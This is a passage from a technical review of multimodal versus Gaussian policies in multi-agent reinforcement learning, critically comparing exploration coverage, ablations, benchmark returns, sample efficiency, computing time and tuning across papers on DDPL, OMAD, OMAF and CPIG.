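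The difference in coverage could be a result of finding the reward. A team has to touch all four targets to succeed, so any team that has learned the task will have high coverage, whatever its policy. Counting only the visits before the first reward would avoid this problem. Evenly spread visits also don't imply that the action distribution has several peaks, because a deterministic policy that touched the four targets in a fixed order would produce a similar map.

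Li, Zhong and colleagues compared the coverage of OMAD, their diffusion method, with that of HASAC and HATD3 on the four-legged Ant robot with two agents. They took the states each method stored in its first 250,000 steps, plotted them along two of the state's many dimensions, and divided that plane into 1,368 squares. OMAD visited 68.3% of the squares, HASAC 55.0% and HATD3 48.4%.

Li, Li and colleagues repeated the measurement for OMAF, the one-step flow method, with the same robot and number of steps but a different pair of dimensions and 1,750 smaller squares. They also included MAFlowRL and MAMFPO, two single-agent flow methods that they had extended to teams.

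| Method | Type of policy | Squares visited | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMAF | flow, one step | 1,162 | 66% |
| OMAD | diffusion | 958 | 55% |
| HATD3 | deterministic plus noise | 942 | 54% |
| MAFlowRL | flow | 861 | 49% |
| HASAC | Gaussian | 826 | 47% |
| MAMFPO | flow | 819 | 47% |

On these dimensions, OMAD's lead over HATD3 shrinks from 20 percentage points to one, and HATD3 overtakes HASAC. The result therefore depends heavily on which part of the state is measured. (Li, Li and colleagues give the dimensions as 13 and 23 in one place and as 15 and 25 in another.) Two of the four generative policies visited fewer squares than HATD3, so a flexible policy class does not guarantee broad exploration.

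Wide coverage also didn't coincide with high returns. HATD3 visited more of the Ant's state space than MAMFPO or MAFlowRL, but it scored only 6 on a scale from 0 to 100 that averages ten tasks, while MAMFPO scored 42 and MAFlowRL 39. Something other than coverage must explain at least part of MAMFPO's and MAFlowRL's advantage in returns.

The Ant is also an awkward choice for measuring exploration. Its reward is dense and favours speed, so a team that learns to run sooner may reach more states just by running better. Random actions at the start of training also complicate the comparison. OMAF acts randomly for its first 50,000 steps, which supply a fifth of the states in the count. The other methods kept the settings of their own implementations, so their random phases may have had a different length. Neither paper reports how much these coverage figures vary across runs.

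### Changing only the policy

Zhang and colleagues tested the cause more directly with a matched ablation, running DDPL once with diffusion policies and once with Gaussian ones. The Gaussian team's return levelled off early at about 0.65, while the diffusion team's rose to about 2. Zhang and colleagues don't name the task, but the scale matches their two StarCraft battles, where the maximum return is 2.

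If these battles split the return between damage and winning in the standard way, a win earns the full 2 points, so the Gaussian team won at most a third of its battles and may have won none. It had learned to do damage, which earns a small reward, without learning to win. The task resembles the constructed example with the hidden goal because small rewards give the critic some information long before the agents find the large one.

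Zhang and colleagues also plot the policies' actions in one representative state, using two action components from different agents. The diffusion policies had several peaks early in training. The Gaussian policy's single peak hardly changed after the team had settled. None of the other papers comes as close to linking the peaks to the outcome. But a plot of one state can't show how often the policies had several peaks, or whether actions under the extra peaks led to the first wins.

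A stronger Gaussian algorithm would probably not have closed the gap with the diffusion policies. HASAC, which adds an entropy bonus to Gaussian policies, reached 0.86 and 0.77 on the two battles. The bonus may therefore add 0.1 or 0.2, compared with more than 1 for the diffusion policies.

Replacing the policy also changed more than the number of peaks. The denoising loss can only train a denoising network, so the Gaussian version must have used a different loss. Even with a single peak, a diffusion policy can make the components of a single agent's action depend on one another, which a Gaussian with a separate spread for each component cannot do. Zhang and colleagues lightly tuned DDPL's policy learning rate and took the remaining settings from another diffusion algorithm's code. They report no separate tuning for the Gaussian version.

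The appendix of Li, Zhong and colleagues also tests OMAD with Gaussian policies as a control. On Navigation with three agents and dense rewards, OMAD scored −23.9 ± 1.1 with diffusion policies and −26.1 ± 2.9 with Gaussian ones. The Gaussian version scored about the same as HATD3 (−26.2) and slightly worse than HASAC (−25.1), so OMAD's elaborate critic gave no visible advantage on its own. But with five runs each, the difference between the diffusion and Gaussian versions is only about 1.6 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

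In an ablation of CPIG on sparse Navigation, Fu and colleagues replaced the consistency policy with a deterministic one, and the team quickly converged to a local optimum. This change removes both the extra peaks and all of the policy's own randomness, so the ablation doesn't show whether the extra peaks themselves helped. A Gaussian policy might have done nearly as well as the consistency policy.

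In another test, Fu and colleagues replaced only CPIG's consistency policy, using either a diffusion model or an accelerated version of one.

| Sparse task | HATD3 | CPIG | CPIG with diffusion | CPIG with accelerated diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 8.9 | 19.3 | 25.9 | 20.5 |
| HalfCheetah, 2 agents | 805 | 965 | 944 | 914 |
| Humanoid, 17 agents | 903 | 1,144 | 992 | 879 |

All three versions did much better than HATD3 on Navigation, so the gain there doesn't depend on one particular generative model. It might not depend on generative models at all, since the three versions also share the imitation of past successes and the inferred codes. On Humanoid, results ranged from 27% better than HATD3 to slightly worse, depending on the generative model. The table has no column for CPIG with a Gaussian actor, which would have helped show how much the generative models contribute.

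Li, Li and colleagues did not report a control run of OMAF with a Gaussian actor. They did vary the number of sampled actions in the critic's target, the network architecture, the number of flow steps and the temperature.

### Benchmarks with dense rewards

The remaining results cover more tasks, but most of them have dense rewards, and the algorithms differ in several ways. Zhang and colleagues compared DDPL with HASAC, HAPPO and MAPPO on eight tasks, with three runs per method. They reported the highest average return each method reached at any point in training.

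| Task | DDPL | Best baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 2 agents | 6,650 ± 94 | 6,302 ± 423 (HASAC) | +5.5% |
| Ant, 4 agents | 6,460 ± 242 | 6,409 ± 162 (HASAC) | +0.8% |
| Ant, 8 agents | 6,633 ± 122 | 6,205 ± 154 (HASAC) | +6.9% |
| HumanoidStandup, 17 agents | 172,374 ± 24,918 | 167,492 ± 10,144 (HAPPO) | +2.9% |
| ShadowHandOver | 669 ± 45 | 532 ± 27 (HASAC) | +26% |
| StarCraft, 3 units against 5 | 2.00 ± 0.00 | 0.86 ± 0.06 (HASAC) | +133% |
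| StarCraft, 6 units against 8 | 1.97 ± 0.02 | 0.77 ± 0.03 (HASAC) | +156% |
| Reference | −10.35 ± 0.52 | −9.59 ± 0.35 (HASAC) | 0.76 lower |

DDPL had the highest return on seven of the eight tasks and scored below HASAC on Reference. Its lead is small on the walking and standing robots, and in two cases well within the variation between runs. The large gains are on the StarCraft battles, where a substantial part of the reward arrives only with a win. This agrees with CPIG's results, where the advantage also appeared mainly with sparse rewards.

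In ShadowHandOver, one simulated robot hand passes an object to another. HAPPO and MAPPO, which use only fresh experience, scored about 18 and 17. DDPL and HASAC reuse old experience, and both scored above 500. Reusing experience seems to have mattered far more on this task than replacing the Gaussian policy.

The learning curves are also consistent with DDPL exploring more broadly. In the battle of three units against five, DDPL had lower returns than the baselines at first and then improved rapidly. Zhang and colleagues attribute the early lag to broader exploration, but a diffusion policy could produce the same curve just because it takes longer to train.

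OMAD's gains on dense tasks are often larger. Li, Zhong and colleagues tested it on ten tasks with five runs each, and it had the highest average on nine, with HASAC marginally ahead on the tenth. On HalfCheetah with two agents, OMAD reached 14,369, compared with 8,836 for HASAC. The researchers also ran two single-agent diffusion algorithms, MADPMD and MASDAC, with one central policy controlling the whole team, which can represent joint plans that separate policies cannot. Both algorithms still did worse than HASAC and HATD3 on all three particle tasks, though they did better than both on most of the robot tasks. Li, Zhong and colleagues conclude that an expressive policy also needs a good critic.

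The critic makes it hard to attribute OMAD's lead to its policy. OMAD and OMAF both use CrossQ, a critic design that uses batch normalisation to learn from fewer samples, and OMAD's critic also predicts a whole distribution of returns. On HalfCheetah with six agents, OMAD scored about 11,065 when the critic's upper limit on returns was 3,000. It scored 5,361 with a limit of 2,500 and 7,697 with a limit of 3,500. HASAC scored 8,714 on this task, so either change to the limit put OMAD behind HASAC.

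Li, Li and colleagues report that OMAF performed best across ten tasks in under 2 million steps, with three runs each. Their summary score averages each method's peak returns after rescaling every task so that the best method gets 100 and the worst gets 0. Here too, part of the lead over Gaussian methods could come from the architecture, because OMAF's actor is a Transformer and replacing it with simpler networks lowered returns on the Ant.

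| Method | Average score over ten tasks |
|---|---|
| OMAF | 99.5 |
| OMAD | 81.6 |
| MAMFPO | 42.1 |
| MAFlowRL | 39.1 |
| HASAC | 11.7 |
| HATD3 | 6.2 |

All four generative policies rank above both unimodal ones, which is stronger evidence than the success of a single algorithm. But rescaling spreads the results over 100 points whether the original returns were close or far apart, so the scores are a poor guide to the size of the differences. The ranking also comes from short training runs, and Li, Li and colleagues note that several baselines kept improving with more steps.

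Comparing results across papers is risky too. On the two-agent Ant task, HASAC scored 6,302 in Zhang and colleagues' experiments and 6,980 in Li, Zhong and colleagues' experiments. That difference is almost twice DDPL's lead over HASAC on the same task, and it may come from the simulator version or the training setup. On Reference with dense rewards, CPIG finished slightly ahead of HASAC, and DDPL finished slightly behind it.

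### Does the advantage grow with the team?

Zhang and colleagues argue that the Gaussian's limitations worsen as the number of agents grows. Multi-agent MuJoCo allows a rough check because it can divide the same robot among different numbers of agents. The table shows each method's lead over HASAC.

| Robot and method | Smaller team | Larger team |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, DDPL | +5.5% (2 agents) | +0.8% (4 agents), +6.9% (8 agents) |
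| Ant, OMAD | +7.7% (2 agents) | +12% (4 agents) |
| HalfCheetah, OMAD | +63% (2 agents) | +27% (6 agents) |
| HalfCheetah with sparse rewards, CPIG | +20% (2 agents) | +13% (6 agents) |

OMAD's lead shows no consistent trend as the number of agents increases, though it trained for fewer steps on the six-agent HalfCheetah than on the two-agent one, which may have lowered its lead there. Dividing a robot among more agents makes coordination harder but doesn't add new ways to walk, so this comparison could miss an effect that depends on the number of good joint plans.

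Navigation is a better test in this respect. Twenty agents can divide twenty landmarks among themselves, one each, in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, although their starting positions make some of these much better than others. Li, Li and colleagues ran the dense-reward version with 10 and 20 agents.

| Method | 10 agents | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|
| OMAF | −429 ± 8 | −1,433 ± 15 |
| OMAD | −445 ± 3 | −1,801 ± 37 |
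| HATD3 | −464 ± 17 | −1,445 ± 41 |
| MAFlowRL | −467 ± 23 | −1,541 ± 56 |
| HASAC | −471 ± 14 | −1,452 ± 18 |
| MAMFPO | −478 ± 8 | −1,681 ± 46 |

With 10 agents, OMAF ranked first and OMAD second. With 20, OMAD ranked last, and OMAF's lead over HATD3 was smaller than the variation between runs. The other two generative policies also did worse than HATD3 and HASAC. Miscoordination is a plausible reason, since agents that might each go to any of several landmarks can head for the same one. Li, Li and colleagues did not test that explanation, and the larger joint action space might instead have made the generative policies harder to train. Either way, the results for the largest teams do not support the prediction that multimodal policies gain more as teams grow.

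### Rewarding novelty instead

Researchers worked on sparse rewards in teams for years before trying diffusion policies. Most earlier methods keep an ordinary policy and change what the agents are rewarded for. CMAE, developed by Liu, Jain and colleagues, searches small parts of the state first. It counts how often the team has visited each configuration of a few state variables, then picks a rarely visited one as a goal for all the agents.

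Other methods reward a team for behaving differently from its earlier versions. *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2022) trains one policy after another. When an episode is unlike anything the earlier policies would do, the new policy learns from the ordinary reward. Otherwise it learns from a bonus for being different. *Exploration via Joint Policy Diversity for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Tasks* (Xu, Zhang and Huang, 2023) combines visit counts with a measure of how much the current joint policy differs from previous ones. With these methods, a team can try many plans during training even if each of its policies has only one peak.

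Unlike a multimodal policy alone, a novelty bonus can guide the search even while the critic still gives all actions about the same value, as one did in the maze experiments of Huang, Liang and colleagues.

Fu and colleagues compared CPIG with CMAE and with a continuous version of MAVEN, in which all agents share a random latent, and CPIG clearly outperformed both. On sparse Navigation, CPIG scored 19.3, CMAE 7.6 and MAVEN 4.9. On Reacher4, they scored 50.0, 36.1 and 28.5. CMAE averaged 219.3 and MAVEN 188.7 over the six sparse tasks, both lower than HASAC, which has no special method for exploring as a team.

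These results are weak evidence against rewarding novelty. Fu and colleagues had to adapt both MAVEN and CMAE to continuous tasks, making MAVEN search for good actions by repeated sampling and giving CMAE a hashing scheme for counting continuous states. Both methods also had the lowest averages with dense rewards, where exploration matters least, which suggests that they learned poorly in general. They trailed HASAC by less when rewards were sparse. MAVEN's average was 40% below HASAC's with dense rewards and 23% below with sparse ones, while CMAE's was 32% below with dense rewards and 10% below with sparse ones.

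A fairer baseline would be HASAC with a modern novelty bonus, since HASAC already handles continuous actions well. The experiments on DDPL, OMAD and OMAF include no novelty method, so it is unknown whether a team gains more from a multimodal policy than from a Gaussian policy with a novelty bonus, or whether combining a multimodal policy with the bonus works best.

### Do the peaks cause the gains?

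Work on robot imitation gives a further reason for doubt. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) evaluated diffusion and flow policies that learn from demonstrations. It attributes their success to computing an action in several steps, with supervision for the intermediate steps and a suitable amount of noise during training, rather than to representing several peaks in the action distribution. A simple two-step regression policy with these features performed about as well as flow policies.

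Imitation involves no exploration. The demonstrations are fixed, so a policy that ignores one of two good actions loses nothing if the other works. But an agent that learns from its own experience stops collecting data on the actions it drops. The single-agent results of He and colleagues fit this explanation, since their mixtures helped most with unshaped rewards.

Still, the alternative explanation could apply to teams as well. On the Ant, OMAD returned about 6,000 with eight denoising steps and less than 4,500 with two or four. More steps let a policy represent sharper peaks, but they also give it more computation per action, and the experiment cannot separate these effects. OMAF did well on the same robot with a single step, so repeated computation is evidently not essential there.

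An experiment could settle the question by changing only the policy and keeping the algorithm, critic, network size and tuning budget fixed. The simplest change would be from one mixture component to five, since a one-component mixture is a Gaussian and the rest of the code could stay the same. Testing a diffusion policy and a Gaussian with correlated components as well would show whether other kinds of flexibility bring any further gain.

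The most informative control would keep the diffusion policy and its training the same and change only how the agents act while they collect experience. In each state, an agent would draw its action from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the diffusion policy. For a policy with equal peaks at −0.5 and 0.5, the Gaussian would be centered at zero with a standard deviation of about 0.5. The agent's actions would vary as much as before but would no longer cluster around two separate values. If the team then took longer to find the reward, the diffusion policy's advantage would probably come from its separate peaks. If the team did just as well, the advantage would have to come from training or computation.

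Experiments would need to train each policy on the same task with dense rewards, with completely sparse rewards, and with sparse rewards plus small hints towards several plans. If the Boltzmann argument is right, extra peaks should help mainly in the version with hints, because dense rewards make exploration easy and completely sparse rewards leave the critic flat. Adding a novelty bonus to the completely sparse version should make extra peaks help there too. Repeating the comparison with and without a shared latent, in teams of different sizes, would show how much miscoordination reduces the benefit.

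The main outcome should be the time until the first reward, with coverage counted only up to that point. The experiment also needs far more runs than the usual three to five. If one policy finds the reward in 50% of its runs and another in 80%, researchers need about 40 runs of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. With five runs each, the policies would succeed an average of 2.5 and 4 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

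## What multimodal policies cost in samples, computation and tuning

How long a team takes to learn depends on how many environment steps it needs and how much computing time each step takes. An algorithm that needs few steps is sample-efficient, which matters most on real robots because they must carry out every step in real time. In a fast simulator, steps take little time, so computing time matters more. Multimodal policies often need fewer steps than Gaussian ones but more computation per step.

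### Why broad exploration starts slowly

A team that tries several plans spends part of its time on bad ones. Suppose it knows a plan that earns 0.65 per episode, and the alternatives it tries earn nothing until it finds one that earns 2. If it spends 30% of its episodes on alternatives, it averages 0.46 per episode until then, compared with 0.65 if it always repeated the known plan. The loss grows when agents explore independently. If three agents each try something else 10% of the time, all three follow the known plan in 73% of episodes. With 20 agents, all of them follow it in only 12%.

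DDPL's slow start and later lead in the StarCraft battle of three units against five fit this pattern, and Zhang and colleagues regard the slow start as a trade-off for finding better equilibria. Which method looks more sample-efficient therefore depends on the target return. The baselines reach a low enough target with fewer samples, but none of them reached a return of 1.

### What the efficiency ratios measure

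Li, Zhong and colleagues report that OMAD is 2.5 to 5 times as sample-efficient as the baselines, measured by how many steps each method needs to reach the baseline's peak return. This measure can exaggerate the difference when the baseline's learning curve is nearly flat. Suppose a baseline reaches a return of 6,900 after 3 million steps and peaks at 6,980 after 9 million, while OMAD passes both returns at about 2 million. OMAD is then 4.5 times as efficient by the higher return but only 1.5 times by the lower one, although the two differ by about 1%.

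Li, Li and colleagues report an improvement of up to 10.5 times for OMAF. Their appendix describes a related score based on a fixed target return for each of ten tasks. They count the steps each method's average learning curve takes to first reach the target, convert that count into a ratio, and average the ratios. They also timed each method on the Ant robot with two agents.

| Method | Average sample-efficiency ratio | Seconds per 100,000 steps on Ant |
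|---|---|---|
| OMAF | 9.51 | 1,428 |
| OMAD | 5.61 | 1,701 |
| MAFlowRL | 4.91 | 2,982 |
| MAMFPO | 4.32 | 1,808 |
| HATD3 | 2.32 | 98 |
| HASAC | 1.39 | 85 |

A method that misses the target gets a ratio of 1, so the ratio is probably the full budget of 2 million steps divided by the steps the method needed. By this score, OMAF is about 6.8 times as efficient as HASAC and 4.1 times as efficient as HATD3.

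The scores also depend on the choice of targets. The target on Ant is 3,510, about half of what HASAC reached in the OMAD experiments after much longer training, so the score mostly measures early progress. The target on HalfCheetah with six agents is 10,000, which neither HASAC nor HATD3 reached in those experiments, even with 10 million steps.

Averaging ratios also gives extra weight to tasks that a method learns quickly. If 2 million steps are available per task, and a method needs 100,000 on one task and 1 million on another, its ratios are 20 and 2, which average 11. But it uses 1.1 million of the 4 million steps available in total, so the overall reduction is only a factor of 3.6.

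### Savings from the critic and from replay

Part of the saving in samples may come from the critics rather than the policies. OMAD and OMAF both use the sample-saving CrossQ design for their critics, and OMAD's critic has two wide layers of 2,048 units each. MADPMD and MASDAC also use diffusion policies, but they learned more slowly than OMAD. Comparing OMAD's learning speed with that of its Gaussian version could isolate the policy's contribution, but Li, Zhong and colleagues report only the Gaussian version's final return on one task, not its learning speed.

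Replaying old experience also saves samples. As printed, OMAF's algorithm adds one transition to its buffer at every environment step and draws 512 for training, so it uses each transition about 512 times on average. HASAC and HATD3 also replay experience, so replay alone can't explain OMAF's lead over them. Replay probably explains part of DDPL's lead over MAPPO and HAPPO, which learn only from fresh experience. CPIG also imitates its past successes, and Fu and colleagues found that CPIG was less sample-efficient without this imitation.

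### Computing time

Fu and colleagues measured how long one training iteration takes with CPIG's consistency policy and with the two diffusion versions.

| Task | HATD3 | Consistency | Accelerated diffusion | Full diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 21 ms | 48 ms | 166 ms | 316 ms |
| HalfCheetah, 2 agents | 12 ms | 37 ms | 129 ms | 247 ms |
| Humanoid, 17 agents | 155 ms | 249 ms | 1,645 ms | 2,133 ms |

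Full diffusion takes about 117 ms more per agent than HATD3 on both HalfCheetah and Humanoid, so the added time grows in proportion to the number of agents. The consistency policy adds about 12 ms per agent on HalfCheetah and 6 ms on Humanoid.

On Navigation, full diffusion earned 34% more reward than the consistency policy but took 6.6 times the computation, which may have been worthwhile. On the two larger tasks, it was slower and earned less reward.

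In OMAD, denoising takes up a much smaller share of the total. Li, Zhong and colleagues found that eight denoising steps were enough on the two-agent Ant, since 12 and 16 did no better. Going from eight steps to 16 raised the training time from 22 to 26 hours. Each step therefore adds about half an hour, so all eight take only about four of the 22 hours. If everything else stayed the same, a one-step policy would reduce training time by about 16%. OMAF did take 16% less time than OMAD in the timings above, but its networks and hardware also differed.

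Zhang and colleagues timed DDPL on the task with two robot hands, but the column labels in their table appear to be swapped. They write that choosing an action takes less than 1 ms, and that training takes 39% less time than with DACER and 81% less than with QVPO. These statements match the numbers only if the column labelled "inference" contains the training times. The table below assumes this is the case.

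| Policy | Choosing actions | One training step |
|---|---|---|
| DDPL, diffusion | 0.82 ms | 3.68 ms |
| DDPL, Gaussian | 0.37 ms | 2.60 ms |
| DACER | 0.81 ms | 6.05 ms |
| QVPO | 0.78 ms | 19.72 ms |

Even with 20 denoising steps, DDPL's diffusion policy takes only 2.2 times as long to act as the Gaussian version and 1.4 times as long to train. DACER is slower to train because it sends the critic's gradient back through the whole denoising chain, whereas DDPL's loss trains each denoising step separately. (DACER and QVPO controlled both hands with one central policy, so the comparison with them is not exact.)

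The overhead of diffusion ranges from 1.4 times for DDPL to about 21 times for CPIG's diffusion version on HalfCheetah. DDPL's figure is the better estimate of the policy class's overhead because it compares two versions of one algorithm, whereas CPIG and HATD3 differ in more than their policy class.

### When fewer steps save time

OMAF is 6.8 times as sample-efficient as HASAC but takes about 17 times as long per step, so by these figures it would take about 2.5 times as long to reach its targets in simulation. Slower environments favor OMAF. If each environment step took only 1.5 ms longer, the two methods would take equally long. On robots that make five decisions per second, like the pair that carried a load in the HA-DiPO experiments, OMAF would finish about six times sooner.

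These estimates are rough because they combine efficiency scores from ten tasks with timings from one, and because Li, Li and colleagues did not run all the methods on the same hardware. They list 680 graphics processors for OMAD and 12 for OMAF, but many runs presumably shared the 680, since OMAD's actors are small networks. The number of processors is therefore a poor measure of the computation one run needs.

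Li, Zhong and colleagues write that OMAD generally outperforms HASAC and HATD3 in the same computing time. The later timings suggest the opposite, because at those speeds 10 million steps of HASAC would take about 2.4 hours and 3 million steps of OMAD about 14 hours. Hardware differences could explain some of this disagreement. A million steps of OMAD would take less than five hours at the later speed, but the denoising study reported 22 hours for runs of the same length.

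### How much tuning the methods need

OMAD's best temperature depends on the task. A fixed value of 0.1 was too high for Ant, but on HalfCheetah with six agents, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 all gave average returns between about 8,500 and 9,200, with wide variation between runs. A value of 0.025 gave 10,635. Automatic adjustment reached 11,065 on HalfCheetah with much less variation and matched the best fixed settings on Ant, so it removes much of this tuning.

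OMAD's critic is harder to set up, because results on the same HalfCheetah task depended heavily on its upper limit for returns.

| Upper limit | 2,000 | 2,500 | 3,000 | 3,500 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 5,290 | 5,361 | 11,065 | 7,697 | 8,773 |

The right limit is hard to predict from the reward scale. A return of 11,000 over the usual 1,000 steps is worth only about 1,100 after discounting, well below 2,000. The critic's values also include the entropy bonus, which may explain part of the difference. The return was around 11,000 with 25, 50 or 100 grid points but fell below 7,000 with 150 or 200. These results show that a modest change to one setting can halve the return, although Li, Zhong and colleagues describe them as evidence of robustness.

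OMAD and OMAF also use different settings for each task. OMAD's learning rates differ by a factor of 200 between tasks, and its upper limits range from 200 to 50,000. OMAF has separate learning rates for its actors and critics, a limit on gradient size that ranges from 0.1 to 10,000, and a task-specific weight for choosing among sampled actions. The efficiency ratios exclude the samples used to search for good settings. For example, trying five values of one setting for a million steps each takes 5 million steps.

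DDPL appears less sensitive. In the battle of three units against five, Zhang and colleagues got similar final returns with 10, 20 and 30 denoising steps and with three different noise schedules. But this is only one task, and DDPL scored close to the maximum, which could hide differences between settings. They also did not vary the policy learning rate in this test, though they had lightly tuned it. That rate controls how fast the policy concentrates on high-valued actions, so it could matter more for exploration than the noise schedule.

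Changing the number of intention codes in CPIG makes little difference, according to Fu and colleagues.

### When to stop exploring and commit

If the best final policy tends to be deterministic, as Fu and colleagues argue, the team should settle on one plan at some point.

When the team should commit to a plan depends on how long it would benefit from a better one. In the earlier example, the known plan earns 0.65 and an undiscovered one would earn 2. If an exploratory episode earns nothing and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the better plan, it is worthwhile only if at least about 4,800 episodes remain. As the search keeps failing, the team should lower its estimate of that chance and commit sooner. If only the final policy matters, rewards lost during training don't matter, and exploration is limited only by the available steps and computing time.

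DDPL's policy narrows on its own because each update shifts more probability to the actions that the critic rates highest. It can narrow too early if the critic hasn't yet learned about the better plan. OMAD, by contrast, adjusts its temperature to maintain a fixed level of randomness, so it doesn't automatically become deterministic at the end of training. A schedule could lower that level gradually, much as in the billiards method of Kim and colleagues.

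Agents in a team also need to commit to the same plan, and an agent whose policy narrows early can draw its partners towards a mediocre plan. Lowering the temperature for all agents together reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since small differences can still decide which plan the team settles on. Keeping alternative plans after training makes sense mainly when the environment may change, as in the mazes where Wang and colleagues blocked the shortest routes.

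### When a Gaussian is the better choice

A Gaussian policy is usually the better choice when the reward is dense and guides the team towards good behaviour. A multimodal policy may still get a somewhat higher return in such tasks, but much of the gain could come from a better critic, which can be combined with a Gaussian policy. A Gaussian policy is also usually better when the simulator is fast and computing time is the main constraint, because HASAC can run millions of extra steps in the time that OMAD or OMAF needs for its additional computation.

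A unimodal policy is also the safer choice when there is little time for tuning, or when the training method needs exact action probabilities, as PPO does. The same is true for large teams without a shared signal, because agents may miscoordinate and OMAD did poorly in Navigation with 20 agents.

If the reward is exactly zero until the first success, a multimodal policy has no useful peaks to follow, so a Gaussian policy with a bonus for visiting new states is a less resource-intensive first attempt. A multimodal policy justifies the extra resources when environment steps take a lot of time or money, or when a team with Gaussian policies keeps settling on a mediocre plan even though small rewards already point towards several others.
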